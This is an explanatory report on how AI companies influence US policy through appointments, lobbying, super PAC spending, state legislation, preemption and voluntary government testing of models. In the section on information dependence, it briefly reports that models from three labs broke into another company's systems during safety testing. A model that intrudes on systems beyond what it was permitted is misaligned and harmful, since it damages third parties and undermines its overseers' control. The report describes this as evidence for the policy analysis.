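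The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict of interest on AI, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. However, The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) used his financial disclosures to count 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

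Much of the gap comes from how the White House classified the companies. It counted only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although all 438 promote AI products or services. Of the 449 companies, 41 have "AI" in their names. In one waiver, the White House argued that many of the software companies did not yet materially use AI in their core business, but conceded that many probably would.

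The figure of 449 also needs some caution, because many software start-ups were advertising AI by 2025 and a count of stakes does not give their value. Sacks's public filings omit both the value of those stakes and the dates he sold the investments he gave up, so outsiders can't work out how much he stood to gain from any particular policy.

The newspaper mainly describes Sacks's work on chip exports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wanted permission to sell more AI chips abroad, and he and Sacks became close in spring 2025. Sacks argued in White House meetings, as Huang did, that America would beat China by spreading its technology around the world. In May Sacks struck a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates, which alarmed some White House officials. In July the two men argued in the Oval Office for selling chips to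 China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

Policy clearly moved towards what Nvidia wanted, and Nvidia worked for the change. Whether this harmed the public is disputed, since Huang and Sacks argued that export bans help Nvidia's Chinese rivals. It is also unclear whether Sacks's investments affected the policy. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal, and Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Sacks might have held the same views without owning any shares. The episode is better evidence of the influence of private access and a shared outlook than of a financial stake, and a stricter waiver would not have prevented the access or the shared outlook.

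His podcast, *All-In*, raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. It planned to host the July 2025 summit where Trump unveiled his AI plan, and asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, intervened to keep the podcast from being the only host. Hoffman said that no private reception took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event.

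In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who opposed Sacks's policies, said Sacks's judgment worried him more than the conflicts of interest did.

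Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. But in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren noted that under the crypto waiver's terms, the White House had to consult the ethics office but made the decision itself. According to The Lever, Trump had fired the office's director a month before that waiver.

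Sacks's defenders rely more on his expertise. He told Shontell that Washington is full of think-tank intellectuals who "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works". Shontell asks whether readers would rather have AI policy shaped by an experienced investor or by someone like the late Senator Orrin Hatch, who in 2018 asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. Daily Tribune's *Meet David Sacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was grateful to have Sacks. However, Altman also stood to gain from light regulation.

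The argument is a good reason to hire investors, but not to let them keep their investments. A stronger version is that Sacks would have refused the job on stricter terms. Warren's letter cites reports that he turned down a bigger role because he didn't want to leave Craft. Governments that insist on full divestment will lose some candidates, and whether Sacks was worth the exception depends largely on what one thinks of his policies.

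David Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar in March 2026. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg his time as a special government employee had run out. He went on to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Zuckerberg (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). As co-chair, he welcomed the shorter voluntary review of new models in Trump's June 2026 executive order (MLex, 2026, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*).

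### Collin Burns and the cost of a past employer

Burns had the technical background that governments usually struggle to recruit. He had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that he started on a Monday in April 2026, that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, and that officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic (quoted in Slashdot, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

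Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Such an appointment raises reasonable concerns because CAISI tests models from competing companies, and rivals might not trust a recent Anthropic employee with theirs. Officials could also have doubted his findings on Anthropic's own models, whether favourable or unfavourable. But an agency can ask a director to recuse himself from cases involving a former employer, and the government could have considered the problem before it hired him. According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked. That suggests either very poor vetting or an objection to Anthropic itself.

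Past employment is also weak evidence of leniency. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest, although the sample was small. Duchin and Wang (2024) found in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* that senior federal regulators who had moved between business and government regulated more and enforced more strictly.

The White House accepted its adviser Sacks's current stakes in hundreds of companies, but reportedly did not accept a test director's former job at one. The jobs and the decision-makers differed, but the size of the financial conflict doesn't explain the different outcomes. If the anonymous accounts are right, political control explains them better, and the director's tie to the company hurt it.

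Other researchers at frontier developers will have noticed what happened to Burns. Someone who moves from Anthropic to CAISI probably takes a large pay cut, and now also risks losing the job within a week if their former employer quarrels with the president. CAISI may then attract fewer people who know how frontier models work, or attract them only from companies the government favours at the time. Recruiting only from favoured companies could be worse than having no industry recruits, because the testers would share the outlook of the companies with the best government relations. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science and lasted three months.

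### Former officials at AI companies

People also move from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, Beaty (2026) keeps a list of such moves for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Beaty opens the list by citing the industry's disruption of work and its "insatiable demand" for energy and water.

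The entries can be accurate despite that standpoint, and a campaign group may well spot moves that nobody else records. But the list includes only people who took industry jobs, so it can't show whether AI officials leave for industry unusually often. A person's new job also doesn't show what they did in the old one. To show that hope of a job at Anthropic had influenced an official, a researcher would need evidence like the patent data, showing that the official's decisions favoured Anthropic over comparable companies before the official left.

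Some movement between government and industry is normal. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises a survey of 6,430 directors and executives at America's largest listed companies, which found that 495 had worked in government and only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector. A test director who joins a developer belongs to this smaller, more worrying group. The one-year restriction on senior officials gives limited protection, because they may still advise their new employer behind the scenes from the first day.

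### Staff from philanthropy-funded organisations

Conservative critics also complain that foundations worried about AI risk helped to staff the government during the Biden years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces one such chain of connections. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined the White House in March 2021 and hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. The centre received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

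Buchanan joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. He helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that AI fellows hired under the Act might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." He accused large AI companies of using the fellows to pursue an anti-competitive agenda, which would be capture as Stigler described it.

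Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month, so the foundation wasn't paying for his White House work.

This is weak evidence of capture. Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan entered the White House, and its letter supporting the controls came four years later. The policy also had an obvious national security purpose that many people without ties to Moskovitz supported. The newspaper concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them.

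Cruz's complaint is stronger as a point about shared outlook. A foundation that spends $97 million on one research centre influences which specialists are available when a government needs them quickly, and those specialists are likely to take the foundation's concerns seriously. Conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal this kind of influence. Moskovitz addressed the financial tie in 2025 by moving his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity.

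## Lobbying and campaign money in the United States

Companies and their investors can reach many more people through lobbying and campaign spending than through job offers, which can influence only officials who want the job. In 2025 and 2026 the AI industry used both lobbying and campaign spending on a larger scale than before. The amounts are fairly easy to establish, but their effect on the rules is harder to determine.

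### What money can buy

Companies pay lobbyists for access and for help turning what they want into legal text. Suppose Larch's lobbyist sends a legislator's aide two pages of finished amendments the night before a committee votes on an AI bill. The aide, who also covers a dozen other subjects, can paste the amendments into the bill. Managers of the hospitals that Larch's model might endanger may have better suggestions, but they have no one who can draft them as legal text by morning.

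American law caps what a person may give directly to a candidate, but not what super PACs may spend independently on advertising to support an ally or defeat an opponent. Threatening to run such advertising costs much less than running it. A group with $100 million can afford about twelve campaigns at $8 million each, but every legislator who thinks of sponsoring an AI bill has to consider the risk of being one of the twelve targets. If most of them decide against it, the group keeps its money and election records don't show its influence.

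Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the cryptocurrency industry developed this method in 2024, and much of its leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it.

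### Federal lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $4.1 million, according to a list published by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry. Anthropic spent $1.6 million, Nvidia $1.3 million and OpenAI $1 million.

Lobbying by the smaller spenders then grew quickly. From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to the filings examined in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, although a watchdog group had announced $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in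 the lobbying law, so the amounts aren't strictly comparable. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

Anthropic presents itself as the company that wants more regulation. It spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

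The filings also list the topics each company lobbied on. Anthropic's included export controls, children's safety online and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included security tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a bill may be supporting it, opposing it or trying to change one clause. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as telling the Financial Times that the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their growth. The filings alone can't confirm or refute her claim.

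### The super PACs

Lobbying is cheap compared with elections. Anthropic's record quarterly spending on lobbying was about a tenth of a single gift it made to a political group in July 2026.

The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. The network says it wants a national framework for AI instead of differing state rules.

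The network's main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October 2026, according to the election filings described in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. It had paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees, which then bought the advertising. Adding the transfers to the advertising spending therefore counts the same money twice. Larger figures in the press, such as the $125 million the network says it raised in 2025, come from its own announcements. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the network's spending on the elections at no less than $54 million.

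The opposing network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's terms bar the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because funding the group's other work frees other donors' money for elections.

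Meta planned to put $65 million into two super PACs for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance, which favours restrictions on AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, both of whom lost (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

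Much of the advertising never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober, whom Leading the Future also backed, a "MAGA warrior". Voters who elect such candidates have expressed no view on AI policy, but the candidates know who paid for the advertisements.

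The networks' success rates are poor evidence of their power. In the November midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The general-election candidate on whom Leading the Future spent the most, the Republican senator Darline Graham, lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

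White concludes that the AI and crypto industries lost the midterms, and most of their money in competitive races did go to losing candidates. But Democrats won control of Congress in a strong national swing, and Republicans with industry money might have lost by more without it. Neither a defeat in such a year nor a win in a safe seat establishes whether the money had an effect.

Campaign spending is better judged by what the winners do. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm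 than good.

### Donations to the president's committees

AI companies and their leaders have also given to committees tied to Donald Trump. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* lists donations of $1 million each to his 2025 inauguration from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Tools for Humanity, which Altman also co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, a week before the inauguration. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found no other federal campaign donation by the company.

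The super PAC MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to *Who funds MAGA INC.?* on PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles election filings. The sum is remarkable because the Constitution bars Trump from running for president again. The law requires a super PAC to act independently of him, but *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is my money that I control."

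A donor to an ordinary campaign may simply want the candidate to win. That motive is weaker here, so it is more likely that some donors wanted the president's goodwill. Crosby and Sims report that the committee has repeatedly taken large sums from people and companies that were seeking favourable treatment or had recently received it. This is good evidence of a motive, but the administration also had its own reasons for favouring light AI rules. Donors can also telephone the president, and those conversations leave even less of a record.

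### The Manhattan primary

In June 2026 the two networks fought over one congressional seat. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th District in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

Groups spent $19.26 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote an AI law, and $8.15 million opposing him, for a total of $27.41 million, according to election data cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Other reports put Public First's share at $13 million to $15 million because they count fewer allied groups. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. One, from the AI industry group Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him.

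Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 35% to 39.1%. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, gained little for its cause from his defeat, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night, Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

The $8 million spent against Bores, an AI regulator, may not have caused his defeat. He had $19 million behind him, more than twice as much, and Lasher had other advantages. Lasher was expected to win, benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who chose him as his successor. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had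 polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin has a stake in that argument, and a candidate with as much money as Bores would probably have risen in the polls anyway.

A single race can't show how much each of these influences mattered, because nobody can rerun it without the money. It also can't show whether the spending deterred legislators elsewhere. If a legislator in Ohio or Arizona read about Bores and quietly dropped an AI bill, that effect of the $8 million wouldn't appear in the Manhattan result. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the bills introduced before and after the race, both in places where legislators had more reason to fear the network and in places where they had less.

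After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year.

### What happened to the state laws

State legislation is a better test of influence than election results because anyone can compare its drafts. The first case is SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits.

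In August 2024 Wiener removed from his bill a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying in safety certifications. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic had asked for amendments, and Wiener's office openly credited the company with several of them. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

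The amendments are unusually clear evidence of influence, since a company asked for changes and the bill's author said he had made them for that reason. It is less clear whether they harmed the public. Fines imposed only after a disaster are a weak deterrent to a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. But an agency that had to judge safety plans before anyone knew what a good one looked like might have written bad rules. The veto is harder to explain. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Both the companies and members of Congress from his own party had lobbied him hard.

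Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency and independent evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. A summer draft had also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements through federal or European commitments. The law includes a small part of what OpenAI requested, since it lets California accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

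New York's RAISE Act changed most after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or soften the bill. She agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's law, and signed it in December 2025.

| Bill | Dropped or weakened | Survived or added | Who enforces it |
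|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | New state agency; criminal penalties; most penalties before harm | Safety plans; shutdown capability; annual audits | Attorney general, had it become law |
| SB 53, California | Independent audits from 2030 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
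| RAISE Act, New York | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations; a new oversight office | Attorney general; the new office sits in the Department of Financial Services |

In all three cases, the provisions that would have let officials judge or stop a model fared worse than those requiring companies to publish information. Companies pushed in this direction, but a cautious governor might choose the same without any lobbying, particularly one worried about driving a valuable industry to another state. Under the standard that requires proof of cause as well as action, the RAISE Act amendments are at most suspected capture.

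Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped an audit requirement the year before. The Illinois governor signed the bill a month after Bores lost, during the most expensive AI election campaign so far, which suggests that fear of super PACs had not silenced state politicians generally. However, the super PAC networks concentrated on Congress, so state legislators may have felt less exposed.

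How well the laws work also depends on the offices that carry them out. California's Office of Emergency Services normally prepares for wildfires and earthquakes, but its staff will need to recognise when a developer's incident report leaves out something important. An attorney general can sue more easily over a missing report than over an uninformative one.

### The campaign for one national rule

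Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The Brennan Center notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has given Tillis the maximum legal contribution. That maximum is a few thousand dollars, and campaign money did not win the Senate's support for the ban.

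Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. David Sacks, then still the president's AI adviser, was to help draft a proposal for Congress. The order cannot cancel a state law, since only Congress or a court can do that. But a small state may hesitate to pass a law if it expects to have to defend it against the federal government.

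The administration has also used less formal pressure. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused to give up the issue, campaigned against AI super PAC money, and won his race for the state senate in June 2026.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt it (Common Dreams, *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*). Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had objected that a patchwork of state rules would be difficult to comply with (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*).

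There are reasonable arguments for a national rule. A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere didn't vote for its legislators. Fifty definitions of a "serious incident" would create a lot of legal work without making anybody safer, and the burden would fall hardest on small firms. Dealing with some dangers, such as a model that helps foreign hackers, also requires classified information that states don't have.

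But these arguments support replacing state laws with a federal one, and do little to support banning state laws while no federal safety law exists. The state laws also differ less than critics suggest. Hochul's amendments brought New York's law close to California's, and both exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million from their main duties. A federal law could copy the provisions the two share and let states add rules on other subjects. Whether preemption would serve the public therefore depends mostly on what Congress enacted in place of the state laws.

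A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined group can stop or dilute a law much more easily than it can pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made this point to NDTV Profit after the midterms. The threshold makes it harder for Congress to impose new rules on AI companies, but also harder for it to preempt state laws. The industry's best-funded request is for Congress to forbid state regulation. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AI companies had tried and failed to obtain this by July 2026.

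### Companies on opposite sides

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. The organisation, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, treats this as an effort by "Big AI" to get the policies it wants. The total is a useful measure of how much of the argument a few wealthy people financed, but a misleading measure of pressure against regulation because it includes Anthropic's money. The network that Anthropic supports spent heavily to elect a candidate who wrote an AI safety law and whom the other donors wanted to defeat.

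The companies disagreed about SB 1047 after Wiener amended it, and they disagree about chip exports, where Anthropic wants controls and Nvidia wants to sell. People within a single company may also disagree. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, and his company's employees objected.

A researcher who claims that a rule moved towards what "the industry" wanted has to say which company wanted it. The final text of SB 53, for instance, moved away from OpenAI and Meta's preference for no state law, but it ended close to Anthropic's position of requiring transparency and little else. Someone who thinks the public needed compulsory audits could suspect that Anthropic influenced the law, even though most of the industry didn't get what it wanted.

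Rivalry helps the public in one way, since each side has reason to expose the other's tactics and to pay for arguments that would otherwise go unheard. But it doesn't give everyone a backer, because both networks promote AI and get most of their money from technology fortunes. Where OpenAI and Anthropic share an interest, such as limiting their liability for damage, the hospitals in the Larch example can't count on a rich company to take their side.

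## Government dependence on company information

A frontier developer would have influence over officials even if it never hired a lobbyist or gave to a campaign, because it knows things about its models that officials need to know and can't find out on their own. Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the information policymakers rely on. Wagner's work on American agencies was mainly about flooding, but a frontier AI company can also withhold information.

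### What officials need to know

Suppose officials want to judge Larch's new model before its public release. They need to know whether it can break into hospital networks and whether its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) would stop a determined attacker. They also need to know about incidents and how Larch's own staff use the model, since it could do damage long before its release.

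| What officials need to know | What they can learn without the company | What only the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities before release | Very little, beyond guesses from older models | The model itself and the results of internal tests |
| Strength of safeguards | After release, how the public version responds to attack | How the model behaves without safeguards; records of users' attempts to get round them |
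| Incidents | Harm that a victim notices and traces to the model | Near misses, and records linking an attack to a model |
| Internal use | What current or former staff disclose | Which unreleased models staff use, for what, and with what permissions |

Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether other labs had break-ins and did not disclose them. A regulator that looked only at how customers use released models would have missed all three disclosed break-ins.

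Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that such reports alert regulators to dangers they would not otherwise know to look for, but that the duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident". Even with a good definition, the developer is the first to decide whether an event meets it.

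### A voluntary testing agreement, step by step

American officials mostly get access to unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements, from which developers may withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. These gave CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST), access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American labs as participants. In June, a presidential order called for a framework for reviewing the most capable models, and the White House completed it by early August.

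Larch must first determine whether the government wants to see its model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the August framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download.

Someone also has to choose which version of the model to test. A developer saves many versions during training and may keep adjusting the model until release, so testers could spend March on a version that differs from the one customers get in April. Only Larch would know how much had changed. CAISI can also test models after release, which helps, but by then the public is already exposed to any danger. NIST's announcement of the May agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not specify who chooses the version or how long testers get.

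The presidential order asks companies for access to their models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that hands over its model four days before release has still taken part. Four days may be enough for testers to run a standard set of hacking exercises, but probably not to discover that they chose the wrong exercises, build better ones and start again.

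Government testers can get extensive access to models. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about whether a model could attack a hospital network if it refuses to try. They also need the finished version, to see whether the safeguards hold. But even with a month of testing, they won't know what Larch's staff saw the model do over the previous six months unless Larch shares its records. The tests may also be too narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes those under the August framework as cybersecurity assessments, which would give officials no information about biological weapons.

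Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review under the framework, or even disclose that one took place. CBS News could report that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said so. CAISI has also halted its public reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help others do the same. Secrecy about the framework itself is harder to defend. There might be reason to hide its details from the companies being tested, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would see them, which would leave researchers, allied governments and other companies to guess what the framework contains.

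If Larch refuses to take part, the government can do little. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Britain's testers are in the same position. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

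Companies' ability to refuse access could influence testers even when every company cooperates. An agency that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model, which gives the agency a reason to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similarly lopsided relationship between AI companies and private evaluators. This incentive is a reason for concern about CAISI and UK AISI, but it is not evidence that either has softened a finding.

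Developers also have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people who may have classified information about hackers and weapons, and they may hope that voluntary testing will make compulsory testing seem unnecessary. The May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Officials would have known much less about those models without agreements with the companies.

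### What companies put in public comments

Officials also gather information in public. Before an American agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Wagner thought companies could flood this process. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on organised interests that sent massive comments, apparently with the aim of "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

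Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for signs of this in AI policy. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, they collected 40 federal dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. From 13,698 comments, the researchers removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which were mostly from individuals, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and about four in five of its extractions were correct when checked against hand-labelled documents.

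Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but cited comparatively little.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms relying on informal sources and associations making the legal arguments.

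Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. These made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities.

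Most of the research in the comments appears in those from groups other than companies. If companies were overwhelming agencies with studies that nobody else could match, their comments should contain more technical literature than other groups', and more of it should be their own. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that companies capture AI rules through comments alone.

However, the study is too narrow to fully test Wagner's theory. Comparing comments of equal length is a fair way to see how different groups use evidence, but it removes the effect of volume, which was Wagner's main concern. The researchers also excluded attached reports and articles, which may be the largest part of what an agency has to read. And a missing citation can be a sign of dependence. If Larch claims without a citation that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, the agency has no source to check, and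 only Larch could supply one.

Citations do not measure influence either. An official might skim a comment with 60 references and act on one paragraph from the company whose product she regulates. Tran and colleagues could not test for influence because many of the dockets have not produced a rule. They cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, and earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

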